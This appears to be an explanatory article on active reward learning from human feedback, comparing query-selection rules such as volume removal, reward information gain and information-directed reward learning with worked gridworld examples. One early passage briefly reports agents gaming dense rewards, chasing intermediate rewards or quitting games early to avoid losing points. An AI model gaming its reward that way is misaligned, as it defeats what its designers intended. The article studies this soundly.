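# Reward learning that asks only what could change the best policy

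## Learning a reward by asking, and judging it by the resulting policy

Reward learning is a branch of reinforcement learning, the field that trains software agents by trial and error to maximize reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, the formula that scores what the agent does. In reward learning, the agent estimates that formula from people, who rate its behavior or say which of two attempts they prefer. People's time is scarce, so an agent that can choose its questions should choose them well. Many methods choose questions that improve the estimate of the whole reward function, while a smaller group asks only questions whose answers could change the behavior the agent learns.

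### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s) for being in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

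G(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]

An optimal policy, π*, is one with the highest return.

We can split the return into a part that depends on behavior and a part that depends on what people want. Let f be the policy's visitation vector, whose entry for each state is the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted. Let r be the vector of rewards, one per state. Then the return is their inner product, G(π) = ⟨f, r⟩. Suppose an agent walks through three rooms in order and stops, with discount factor γ = 0.9. The visitation vector is (1, 0.9, 0.81). If the rooms are worth 0, 2 and 5, the return is 0 + 1.8 + 4.05 = 5.85. The agent can estimate f by running the policy and counting discounted visits, so it needs people only to learn r.

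### Where the reward comes from

Writing down r is often the hard part. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what reward function would suit a household robot or a car in busy city traffic. When success can be defined cleanly, the reward tends to be sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and an agent that almost never receives a 1 has little to learn from. In practice, according to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, designers often replace such rewards with denser ones. But agents find loopholes in denser rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues' examples include agents that concentrate on intermediate rewards and never reach the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

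People who cannot write the function can still answer questions about it. They can rate a single state, estimate the total return of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), or compare two states or trajectories. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, put all of these into one form, in which the answer y is a weighted sum of rewards plus random noise ε:

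y = c₁ r(s₁) + … + c_N r(s_N) + ε

A weighted sum of state rewards is a rating when it covers one state with a weight of 1, a comparison when it covers two states with weights of 1 and −1, and a trajectory's undiscounted return when it covers the whole trajectory with every weight equal to 1. People can also demonstrate the task, and the learner can infer which reward would make their behavior sensible. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, needs a person who can do the task well, and people often do not demonstrate the behavior they would want from a machine.

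Comparisons are the most common choice. They are generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency, because people judge the options against each other instead of on a scale with no fixed reference point. However, each answer carries little information, since a choice between two options conveys at most one bit.

Human comparisons are also noisy, so the learner needs a model of how answers arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Writing R(τ) for the return of trajectory τ, it sets the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ at

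P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

When two trajectories have equal returns, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the better trajectory's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. A larger reward scale therefore implies more reliable answers. The model also implies that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the likelihood of the data (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This limit often doesn't affect the choice of policy. If all trajectories have the same length, the constant changes every policy's return equally, so the best policy stays the same.

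### Beliefs about the reward

A learner that wants to choose good questions must keep track of what it does not know. The Bayesian way is to hold a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts from a prior, P(r), and after collecting a set of answers D it moves to the posterior,

P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) P(r)

Suppose a robot knows that a person values either apples or corn exactly one point above the other, but has no idea which, so it gives each hypothesis probability 0.5. The robot asks the person to compare the two, and the person picks the apple. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person would pick the apple with probability 0.73 if they prefer apples and 0.27 if they prefer corn, so the posterior probability that they prefer apples rises to 0.73. If the robot repeats the question and the person picks the apple again, it rises to 0.88.

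Entropy measures how spread out such a belief is. For a list of probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. The robot's first belief, split evenly, has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to about 0.84 after one answer. The answer "corn" would have lowered the entropy by the same amount while favoring the other hypothesis, so the robot can calculate before asking that the question's expected information gain is about 0.16 bits. If the person never made mistakes, the answer would supply the full bit. Asking whether the person likes pears would supply no information, because both hypotheses predict the same answer.

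The same calculation works for almost any unknown. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) defines expected information gain as the drop in entropy from prior to posterior, averaged over the possible outcomes of an experiment, and shows that it equals the mutual information between the outcome and the quantity of interest. That quantity can be a model parameter, the location of a function's maximum, or the output of an algorithm. A reward learner can therefore seek information about the entire reward function or about something closer to the decision, such as the difference in return between two policies, which is the target Lindner and colleagues chose.

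Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for allocating effort in clinical trials, is another way to use a posterior. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action only five times, with two successes. An agent that always took the best-looking action would keep choosing the first. Thompson sampling picks the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each is the best. The agent has enough data to rule out the second action, but the third could still be the best.

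In reward learning, each draw is a whole reward function, and acting on it means finding the best policy for it. Repeated draws give a collection of policies, each optimal for some reward function that the answers so far have not ruled out.

### The query loop

The learner begins with a prior over reward functions and a pool of possible queries. It scores each query with a formula called an acquisition rule, asks the person the top-scoring one, and updates its posterior with the answer. It repeats this loop until its budget of questions runs out, then gives the average reward function under its posterior to a planner, the solver or reinforcement-learning algorithm that turns a reward function into a policy. Lindner and colleagues used one such loop for the methods they compared against, changing only how it selects the query.

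Asking one question at a time usually works better than fixing the questionnaire in advance, because each question can be chosen using the earlier answers. Some learners also replan during questioning, either because the acquisition rule depends on which policies could still be best or because they train the policy while asking questions. The second approach is common with neural networks, and it means the policy trains against a reward that keeps changing.

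Nearly all of this literature assumes that the agent can easily interact with its environment and that queries are burdensome, as Lindner and colleagues state explicitly. Experimenters therefore count questions and treat simulation and computing time as secondary. The assumption is reasonable for a robot with a good simulator, but much less so for one that can learn how the world works only by moving around in it. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that interaction is not easy in many applications.

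The other half, that answers take effort to give, is easier to accept. When a person's teaching leaves part of a task unclear, the usual remedy is to ask them to try again. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) object in *Asking Smarter Questions* that this burdens someone who was already struggling. Their robot identifies which features of the task are still unclear and directs its comparison queries at those. In simulation, this beat a standard active-learning method by up to 30.8% when queries were few.

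### Two measures of success

One way to score a learner is to compare its reward function with the true one. Mean squared error takes the gap between the learned and true reward in each state, squares it, and averages over states. Where the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the lane center, researchers often report the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights. This equals 1 when the two weight vectors point in the same direction, whatever their size. Ignoring size makes sense because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The EPIC distance, one of several more elaborate distances that Kaufmann and colleagues review, also ignores certain added terms that do not affect how policies rank, so it is zero for any two reward functions that differ only by positive scaling or by those terms.

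A third accuracy measure, still in use, is how often the learned reward mispredicts a person's preferences. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated learner needed about 958 random queries to reduce this error to 10%, compared with 563 queries chosen by mutual information and 413 chosen by a rule named Boundary Lookahead.

The alternative is to score the policy. The planner finds the best policy π for the learned reward, and the experimenter measures its regret under the true reward, G(π*) − G(π). Zero regret means the agent behaves as well as if it had been told the true reward. Measuring regret directly requires knowing the true reward, so experiments typically replace the person with a program that answers from a reward function hidden from the learner. A deployed learner doesn't know the true reward, but it can still reason about its probable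 regret. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) asks for a policy whose regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the learner's own posterior.

The right measure depends on what the reward is for. Bajgar and colleagues give the example of scientists who want to understand what motivates mice in a maze. These scientists want the reward function itself, so accuracy is the right test. Someone who wants a well-behaved robot needs a good policy, and that goal can call for different questions. Once the learner has established that one action in a given state is worse than another, it doesn't need to find out how much worse, although a learner aiming for an accurate reward might keep asking.

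Regret tests a reward function only through the policy trained on it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that reusing a learned reward to train a new policy from a random start can fail. Low regret is therefore good evidence about the policy but weaker evidence about the reward function.

### The robot and the four foods

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two measures with a small map of square cells, called a gridworld. A robot has to collect food for a person, and the map contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot can take only four steps and cannot pass through walls. More food is always better, but the robot does not know how much the person likes each item. It can ask the person for ratings.

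Only two routes on the map could still turn out to be best. Both collect the cherry and skip the pear, but one goes on to the apple and the other to the corn. Without discounting, and with the foods listed as cherry, pear, apple, corn, the visitation vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Their difference is (0, 0, 1, −1), so the difference in return is the apple's reward minus the corn's. The robot can therefore choose the best route by asking about only the apple and the corn, whereas a learner built to recover an accurate reward function would ask about all four foods. If the robot could ask for a direct comparison of apple and corn, one reliable answer would be enough.

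An invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. The true rewards are 5 for the cherry, 4 for the pear, 3 for the apple and 1 for the corn, and the robot assumes 2 for anything it has not asked about. If it asks about the apple and the corn, it is wrong about the cherry by 3 and the pear by 2, for a mean squared error of 3.25, but it takes the right route and has zero regret. If it asks about the cherry and the pear, its mean squared error is only 0.5, but the two routes look equally good, and if it tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected regret is 1.

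The saving depends on the robot already knowing that only two routes could be best. A person can see that at a glance on a map this small, but on a larger map a planner has to find the routes using a reward function that the learner has not finished learning.

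## Questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about the reward itself

The robot on the food map could skip questions about the cherry and the pear because it judged questions by their effect on its route. Earlier rules score a question by how much its answer would reveal about the whole reward function. Volume removal and reward information gain are the best known of these rules, and the decision-aware methods are meant to outperform them.

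Both come from robotics, where researchers usually assume that the return of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum of known features, R(τ) = ⟨w, Φ(τ)⟩. Learning the reward then means learning the weight vector w.

### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed asking the comparison that eliminates the most hypotheses. When an answer arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. The total shrinks, and the amount lost before the learner rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 is the volume removed. The learner doesn't know which answer it will get, so the original rule, as Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, restate it, maximizes the smaller of the two possible removals:

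max over queries of min{ E[1 − P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | w)], E[1 − P(τ₂ ≻ τ₁ | w)] }

The expectations are over the learner's current beliefs about w. Later versions average over the possible answers instead of taking the worse one. With two options, both versions choose the comparison whose two answers the learner considers closest to equally likely.

Asking questions whose answers are uncertain seems sensible, since the learner gains little from an answer it can already predict. In a driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues' method approached the true reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively. But uncertainty about the answer does not always make a question useful. The question is useful if half the hypotheses predict one answer and half the other, but not if every hypothesis predicts that the person will pick at random.

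Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question can get the maximum score even when its answer reveals nothing about the reward. This happens when the learner shows a person the same trajectory twice, because every weight vector then predicts a 50% chance of either answer.

The rule can fail after a single answer, as in the earlier example of a robot that is unsure whether a person prefers apples or corn. The averaged version of the rule scores a query at 1 − Σ P(q)², where P(q) is the learner's predicted probability of answer q. At even odds, comparing an apple with corn scores 0.5, and so does comparing two identical apples. After the person picks the apple over corn once, the robot's predicted probability of "apple" rises to 0.61, and the score for that comparison falls to 0.48. Comparing identical apples still scores 0.5, so the rule now selects that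 query even though it is useless.

Bıyık and colleagues attribute the success of volume removal to optimizers failing to find the best-scoring question. The search over continuous trajectories settles on a local optimum, which may well be more informative than the global one, but this is an uncomfortable thing to rely on. Lindner and colleagues also tried volume removal, found that it often got stuck, and did not include it among their five main baselines.

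Choosing one question at a time by this rule is guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, provided the learner may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. The guarantee for 95% as much volume requires three times as many questions. However, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that this guarantee is little evidence of learning, because the volume is measured before the posterior is rescaled. For example, comparing a trajectory with itself removes half the volume every time but leaves the posterior unchanged.

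### Reward information gain

The 2019 paper's replacement was to choose the query Q whose answer q has the largest expected information gain about w. Information gain is symmetric, so the expected drop in the entropy H of the weights equals an expected drop in the entropy of the answer:

I(w; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | w, Q)]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights they might have. A question therefore scores high only when the learner cannot predict the answer but the person can give it with confidence.

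Comparing a trajectory with itself now scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, the minimum. A question that splits the hypotheses in half and has a nearly certain answer under each hypothesis scores close to 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Volume removal gives these two questions the same score.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second equally likely to be the person's favorite. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 cuts the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, asking them to choose between 2 and 8 also cuts the range in half and is much easier to answer.

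"Easy" here means easy according to the learner's model of how people choose. If that model is wrong about what a person can distinguish, the second term will be wrong too. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Experiments compared reward information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, using 100 randomly drawn weight vectors and a pool of 500,000 possible queries. Reward information gain recovered the weights faster on all four tasks. It also did so when the simulated person could answer "about equal", an option that stops a comparison of identical trajectories from being the optimal question under volume removal.

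Each participant then answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order. Fifteen people took part in the simulated tasks and 12 in a task with a physical robot arm. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also watched one trajectory planned from each learned reward and tended to prefer the one from information gain. This preference shows that a rule aimed at learning the reward can still improve behavior, which matters when comparing it with decision-aware methods.

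Information gain can also help decide when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty measured on the same scale as information, the learner should stop once every remaining question's penalty exceeds the information it is expected to provide. According to the 2021 article, asking the most informative question at each step has no near-optimality guarantee, contrary to the 2019 paper's claim. The proof would need a form of diminishing returns that still holds after conditioning on the answers received, and information gain lacks this property.

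### The Gaussian case

The rule becomes simple when the learner models the reward as a Gaussian process, which treats the rewards of any set of states as jointly normal. Answers again take the form y = ⟨c, r⟩ + ε, with normal noise of variance σ². If Σ is the learner's current covariance matrix for the rewards, the predicted answer is normal with variance cᵀΣc + σ². If the learner knew the rewards, the variance would be only σ².

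A normal variable with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πe v). Subtracting the second entropy from the first gives

I(r; y) = ½ log₂(1 + cᵀΣc / σ²)

When every question has the same noise, only cᵀΣc varies between questions, so the most informative question is the one whose predicted answer has the largest variance. Lindner and colleagues derive this equivalence and use the variance directly in their experiments.

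The condition of equal noise is necessary. If one question has reward variance 4 and noise variance 4, and another has reward variance 2 and noise variance 0.5, the first has the larger total variance (8 against 2.5) but yields less information (0.5 bits against 1.16).

Equal noise also removes much of the appeal of information gain. The person's uncertainty is now the same for every question, so the term that favored easy questions no longer affects the choice. The person's answers don't affect it either, because in a Gaussian model with fixed settings, Σ depends only on which questions the learner has asked. The learner could therefore choose all the questions in advance.

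On the food map, this rule can make the robot ask about a food that has no bearing on which route is best. Suppose the robot treats the four rewards as independent, with variance 4 for the pear and 1 for each of the others, and that ratings have noise variance 0.25. Rating the pear would yield 2.04 bits of information, and rating any other food would yield 1.16. The robot therefore asks about the pear first, although neither of the routes that could be best goes near it.

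### Accuracy that cannot change behavior

The pear's reward is irrelevant because of the map, but some features of a reward function are irrelevant on every map. The simplest is scale. Bıyık and Sadigh limit weight vectors to a length of at most 1 for this reason, but vectors of different lengths can still point the same way. Because longer vectors imply more reliable answers, a question that reveals only the length can still yield information gain.

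Shaping can make a reward function look very different without changing which policies are optimal. It adds γF(s′) − F(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where F is any function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and F is 10 for one room and 0 everywhere else. An agent that walks into the room gains an extra 9. If it walks out on the next step, it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two changes cancel. In general, the added terms cancel along the whole path except for a constant that depends on the starting state.

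In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) note that many parameter settings can give the same reward function, and many reward functions can give the same behavior. They propose learning the reward only up to a behavioral equivalence class, a set of reward functions that all produce the same behavior by some chosen test. The test might be whether two rewards have the same optimal policy, rank all trajectories in the same order, or predict the same choices with the same probabilities.

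The choice of test determines how much there is to learn. On the food map, if the test is which route is best, there are two classes (leaving out ties), and one reliable comparison is enough. If the test is the order of all four foods, there are 24 classes, and a learner that starts with no information about the order needs at least five two-way comparisons to guarantee identifying the right one. Recovering the exact rewards would take even more. Acquisition rules can include such a test in their scores.

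How much redundancy is there in a realistic task? Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, looked at this in a driving simulator, where a car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared each with the weights of a simulated user in two ways. The weight error measures the angle between the two vectors:

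weight error = ½ (1 − cosine similarity)

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The path error measures behavior. The planner finds the best path for the sampled weights, and the user's true weights then determine how costly that path is:

path error = (cost of this path to the user) / (cost of the user's best path) − 1

The weight errors were spread evenly over their range, while the path errors fell into a few clusters, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously. Large regions of the weight space therefore led to paths that were about equally good for the user. Differences in scale don't explain this, because the weight error ignores the length of the vectors. At least in that driving scene, a learner wastes the person's time when it asks questions to tell apart two weight vectors with the same best path.

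The planner may have exaggerated the clustering. In their experiments, Wilde and colleagues used a general-purpose optimizer that sometimes returned poor paths, and they replaced its path whenever a table of precomputed paths held a better one. If they did the same in this demonstration, the finite table could have given different weights the same path more often than a perfect planner would. The demonstration also covers only one scene with four features, so it doesn't show how much redundancy to expect elsewhere. Wilde and colleagues responded to the redundancy by choosing questions based on regret instead of uncertainty about the weights.

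### Reasons to learn the whole reward

Whether a question is wasted depends on what the learner will do with the reward later. Suppose someone moves a wall on the food map, and the robot must now choose between the cherry, worth 5, and the pear, worth 4. A robot that asked only about the apple and the corn still assumes the cherry and the pear are both worth 2, so it picks one at random and loses half a point on average. A robot that asked about the cherry and the pear chooses correctly, although it did worse on the old map.

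Lindner and colleagues concede that their method, which they designed to find a good policy in a single environment, might not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalizes. They suggest looking for a reward that gives good policies across a distribution of environments. That would keep the focus on decisions, but the designer would have to know roughly which environments the robot will be used in.

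However, path error can predict behavior in new situations better than weight error can. When Wilde and colleagues changed the other car's starting state, path error in the original scene had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new scenes, compared with 0.28 for weight error. In a navigation task whose features described particular places, neither error was predictive. Unasked questions matter most in tasks like this, where good behavior on one trip is little evidence of good behavior on the next.

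Another reason to learn the whole reward is that a person may want to read what a robot has learned before letting it act. If the robot has asked about only the apple and the corn, its value for the pear comes from its prior, and a reader could easily mistake that value for something the person said. The scientists studying mice in a maze need the whole reward even more, since the reward function is the result they are looking for.

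Some users also need to compare any two outcomes, including poor ones that no optimal policy would produce. Ellis and colleagues regard this as close to the original purpose of a reward function. They argue that even for this purpose, information gain about the parameters is the wrong target. A parameter that affects only a few trajectories can add as much entropy as one that affects nearly all of them, so maximizing information gain may lead to as many questions about that parameter, even though it hardly changes the ranking.

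## The two-step rule of information-directed reward learning

Information-directed reward learning (IDRL), the method of Lindner and colleagues, suits a robot that will only ever work on one map. Such a robot has little need to know the reward of a food that no good route passes. Like reward information gain, IDRL picks the question with the largest expected information gain, but it seeks information about the difference in return between two policies, either of which could still be the best.

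### The ideal question and its two problems

The obvious target is the identity of the optimal policy. Every reward function has an optimal policy, so a posterior over reward functions implies a probability for each policy that it is the optimal one. If π* is that unknown policy and y is the answer to query q, the ideal rule would choose

q = argmax over queries of I(π*; y | q)

When the two routes on the food map are equally likely to be best, the robot needs 1 bit of information to know which one is. A perfectly reliable comparison of the apple and the corn would provide that bit, while a rating of the cherry would provide none of it. Lindner and colleagues start from the ideal of choosing the query that gives the most information about the best policy, but they give two reasons for rejecting it.

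The first is that it is intractable in general, because the learner would have to track a probability for every possible policy. In a 10 × 10 gridworld with five actions, the size used in the experiments, there are 5¹⁰⁰ ways to assign one action to each cell, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Sampling doesn't easily solve this. In a large environment, almost every sampled reward function can lead to a slightly different policy, so a few samples reveal little about how the probability is spread across policies.

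The second problem, which would remain even with unlimited computing power, is that the robot can be very uncertain about which policy is best when the choice hardly matters. Suppose it must choose between the apple and the corn, and separately between the cherry and the pear. One food in the first pair is worth 0.01 points more than the other, and one food in the second pair is worth 5 points more. The robot knows these differences but not which foods are better. Four policies are equally likely to be best, so the robot needs 2 bits of information to identify the right one. A reliable answer about either pair supplies 1 bit, so the two questions score equally under the ideal rule. Yet an answer about the first pair raises the robot's expected return by 0.005 points, and an answer about the second raises it by 2.5.

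### Choosing a pair, then a question

IDRL considers a small set of candidate policies instead of all policies, and Lindner and colleagues usually choose the candidates by Thompson sampling. It also works with uncertainty about the candidates' returns rather than about which policy is best, since beliefs about the rewards imply a belief about each candidate's return.

Step 1 finds the two candidates whose difference in return has the highest entropy H:

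(π₁, π₂) = argmax over pairs of H(G(π) − G(π′))

Let D = G(π₁) − G(π₂) be that difference. (In Bayes' rule, D stood for the set of answers; from here on it is the difference in return, and all beliefs take the earlier answers into account.) Step 2 finds the query whose answer is most informative about D:

q = argmax over queries of I(D; y | q)

With five candidates, the default number in the Gaussian-process experiments, step 1 has only ten pairs to compare.

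Step 1 accounts for the size of the stakes because a normal variable's entropy rises with its variance. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the two food choices are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 5. Step 1 then picks two policies that differ in both choices. Nearly all of the variance of D comes from the cherry and the pear, so in step 2 the robot asks about those.

This correction works only if the robot's belief is continuous. In the original example, the robot has only four hypotheses, so D has four equally likely values and each question still gives 1 bit about it. Multiplying D by 100 doesn't change the information gain, so step 2 doesn't consider the stakes once step 1 has fixed the pair. Neither step uses the mean of D, so step 1 can pick a pair whose order is already fairly clear.

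A learner can find out which of two policies is better by learning D, the difference between their returns, without learning either return. On the food map, uncertainty about the cherry makes both returns uncertain but cancels in the difference. If the candidate set contains an optimal policy and no uncertainty remains about the difference in return between any two policies in the set, the learner can identify an optimal policy.

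After each answer, the learner can replace the candidates before it returns to step 1. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) contrasts this online search for the best candidate with choosing which transitions in a fixed dataset to label. The final policy, which the planner optimizes for the posterior mean of the reward, need not be one of the candidates. Because return is a weighted sum of rewards, an optimal policy for the mean reward also has the highest expected return under the posterior.

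### The Gaussian-process version

Both steps reduce to short formulas when the learner models the reward as a Gaussian process. Suppose the rewards have posterior mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let v = f₁ − f₂ be the difference between the two visitation vectors. Then D = ⟨v, r⟩ is a weighted sum of jointly normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean ⟨v, μ⟩ and variance

Var(D) = vᵀΣv

Step 1 picks the pair of policies with the largest variance. A state that both policies visit equally often has an entry of 0 in v, so it doesn't affect the variance, however uncertain its reward is.

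Now suppose the answer to a query is y = ⟨c, r⟩ + ε, with noise variance σ². The standard formula for updating a normal distribution gives the variance that would remain after the answer:

Var(D | y) = vᵀΣv − (vᵀΣc)² / (cᵀΣc + σ²)

Step 2 picks the query that minimizes Var(D | y). The information gain is ½ ln(Var(D) / Var(D | y)) nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

When all queries are equally noisy, reward information gain picks the query whose answer has the largest total variance. Step 2 of IDRL instead divides the squared covariance between the answer and D by that variance, so a large variance lowers a query's score unless the answer also varies with D.

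A question about a state that neither policy visits can still be useful, because Σ records which rewards the learner expects to be similar. In the gridworld experiments, each type of object appears in two places, and the model gives both copies the same reward. Asking about an apple in a sealed-off corner would therefore be as useful as asking about the apple on the route.

As with reward information gain, the person's answers don't affect the variances, which limits how far IDRL adapts. Answers affect later questions only by changing the posterior mean, which changes the policies that Thompson sampling is likely to produce. With fixed candidates and a fixed query pool, the answers would not affect the questions at all.

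This version, which Lindner and colleagues call exact, calculates entropy and information exactly but approximates other parts. The candidate set is a small sample of the plausibly optimal policies, and in larger environments the planner finds only roughly optimal policies. The learner also has to estimate visitation vectors from a limited number of runs when it can't calculate them directly.

### Fitting ratings and comparisons into the formula

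Ratings, comparisons and trajectory returns can all be written as weighted sums of rewards. Lindner and colleagues call a question about such a sum a linear reward query when the noise in the answer is normally distributed. They prove that if the learner's beliefs form a Gaussian process before the answer, they still do afterward, so the same formulas apply after any number of these queries.

For a comparison of two trajectories, c is the difference in how many times they visit each state. If the person compares typical trajectories of the two policies from step 1, and discounting is negligible, c is close to v, so the question is almost directly about D.

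The fit is looser when the person states only a preference and not its strength. Here Lindner and colleagues record the answer as 1 if the person prefers state a and −1 if the person prefers state b. They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and set

P(y = 1) = (1 + r(a) − r(b)) / 2

With rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, the person picks a 75% of the time, and the average answer is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of picking a would be 62%.

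The average answer now has the required linear form, but the variance of the noise is not constant. An answer of 1 or −1 has variance 1 − (r(a) − r(b))², which is 1 when the states are equally good and 0 when their rewards are as far apart as possible. The learner instead assumes normal noise with constant variance, so it treats an easy comparison as no more reliable than a close one. Lindner and colleagues note that IDRL could use other models of human choice if the learner updated its beliefs approximately, as their neural-network version does.

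### The food map in numbers

With the foods in the order cherry, pear, apple, corn, the two routes on the food map give v = (0, 0, 1, −1). Suppose the robot treats the four rewards as independent, with variance 4 for the cherry and 1 for each of the others, and every answer has noise variance 0.25. The pool contains a rating of each food and one comparison, where the person says how much better the apple is than the corn. Before the robot asks anything, Var(D) = 1 + 1 = 2.

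| Query | Var(D) after the answer | Gain about D (nats) | Gain about all rewards (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry | 2.00 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Rate the pear | 2.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Rate the apple | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Rate the corn | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Compare apple with corn | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A rating of the apple has covariance 1 with D and total variance 1.25, so it lowers Var(D) by 1/1.25 = 0.8, to 1.2, for a gain of ½ ln(2/1.2) = 0.26 nats. The comparison has covariance 2 with D and total variance 2.25, so it lowers Var(D) by 4/2.25 = 1.78, to 0.22, for a gain of ½ ln 9 = 1.10 nats. A rating of the cherry has zero covariance with D, so it leaves Var(D) unchanged and its gain is zero.

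IDRL therefore selects the comparison. Reward information gain selects the question about the cherry, which would yield ½ ln(1 + 4/0.25) = 1.42 nats about the rewards but no information about which route is better. The comparison has the same score in both columns because c equals v, so all the information its answer gives about the rewards is also information about D.

The comparison gains 1.10 nats only if the person answers with a number, because 1.10 nats is 1.58 bits, more than a choice between two options can convey. But the ranking doesn't depend on such precise answers. With a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.25, the comparison would still gain 0.55 nats, about twice as much as rating the apple.

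Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the same map with ratings as the only queries and finds that the apple and the corn tie as the best choices. With the variances used here, the robot would ask for a rating of one and then the other, which would reduce Var(D) to 0.4.

A robot that sought information about the two returns, instead of their difference, would first ask for a rating of the cherry, even though it will collect the cherry on either route. That rating would give it 0.91 nats about the pair of returns, compared with 0.29 for rating the apple, because the cherry contributes most of the uncertainty in both returns.

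On this map, choosing questions by reward information gain wastes only one question if the comparison is available, because the robot asks for the cherry's rating first and the comparison next. If only ratings are available, the pear, the apple and the corn tie for second place, and the robot needs three or four questions to cover both the apple and the corn, while with IDRL it needs two. The waste could be much greater on a larger map with many uncertain foods away from the best routes.

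IDRL can also go wrong because it scores one question at a time. Suppose the pool contained only two comparisons, cherry with apple and cherry with corn. Either one alone would lower Var(D) to 1.81, a gain of 0.05 nats, because the robot couldn't tell, for example, whether a high answer meant a good cherry or a bad apple. Together they would lower it to 0.4, a gain of 0.80 nats, because the cherry cancels when the robot subtracts one answer from the other. IDRL would ask both, but if the pool also contained a question that gained 0.06 nats by itself, IDRL would ask that one first.

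### Related rules for bandits

IDRL closely resembles some algorithms for bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, study a learner that never observes its payoff and must infer it from other signals. Their directed information gain measures how much a signal reveals about one weighted sum of the unknowns, and they apply it to the most uncertain difference between two plausibly optimal actions. These calculations match IDRL's two steps, apart from a factor of ½ that doesn't affect the ranking. But because every poor action counts against their learner, it balances information against regret. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends this approach. IDRL needs only a good final policy, so it can use information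 gain alone. Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, also care only about the final choice. Their learner measures items in one set to find the best item in another, like a bartender who pours affordable whiskies to learn which expensive one to recommend. Reward learning with a fixed candidate set is a problem of this kind, where the measurements are queries and the items are visitation vectors. In each round, their algorithm, RAGE, distributes its measurements to minimize the largest uncertainty about any difference between surviving items, then eliminates items that trail by a clear margin. Fiez and colleagues prove that RAGE finds the best item with any desired probability below 1, using a number of measurements within logarithmic factors of the minimum. Lindner and colleagues describe IDRL's two separate steps as an approximation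 to RAGE's joint optimization, which they consider infeasible in their setting, and they prove no such guarantee for IDRL.

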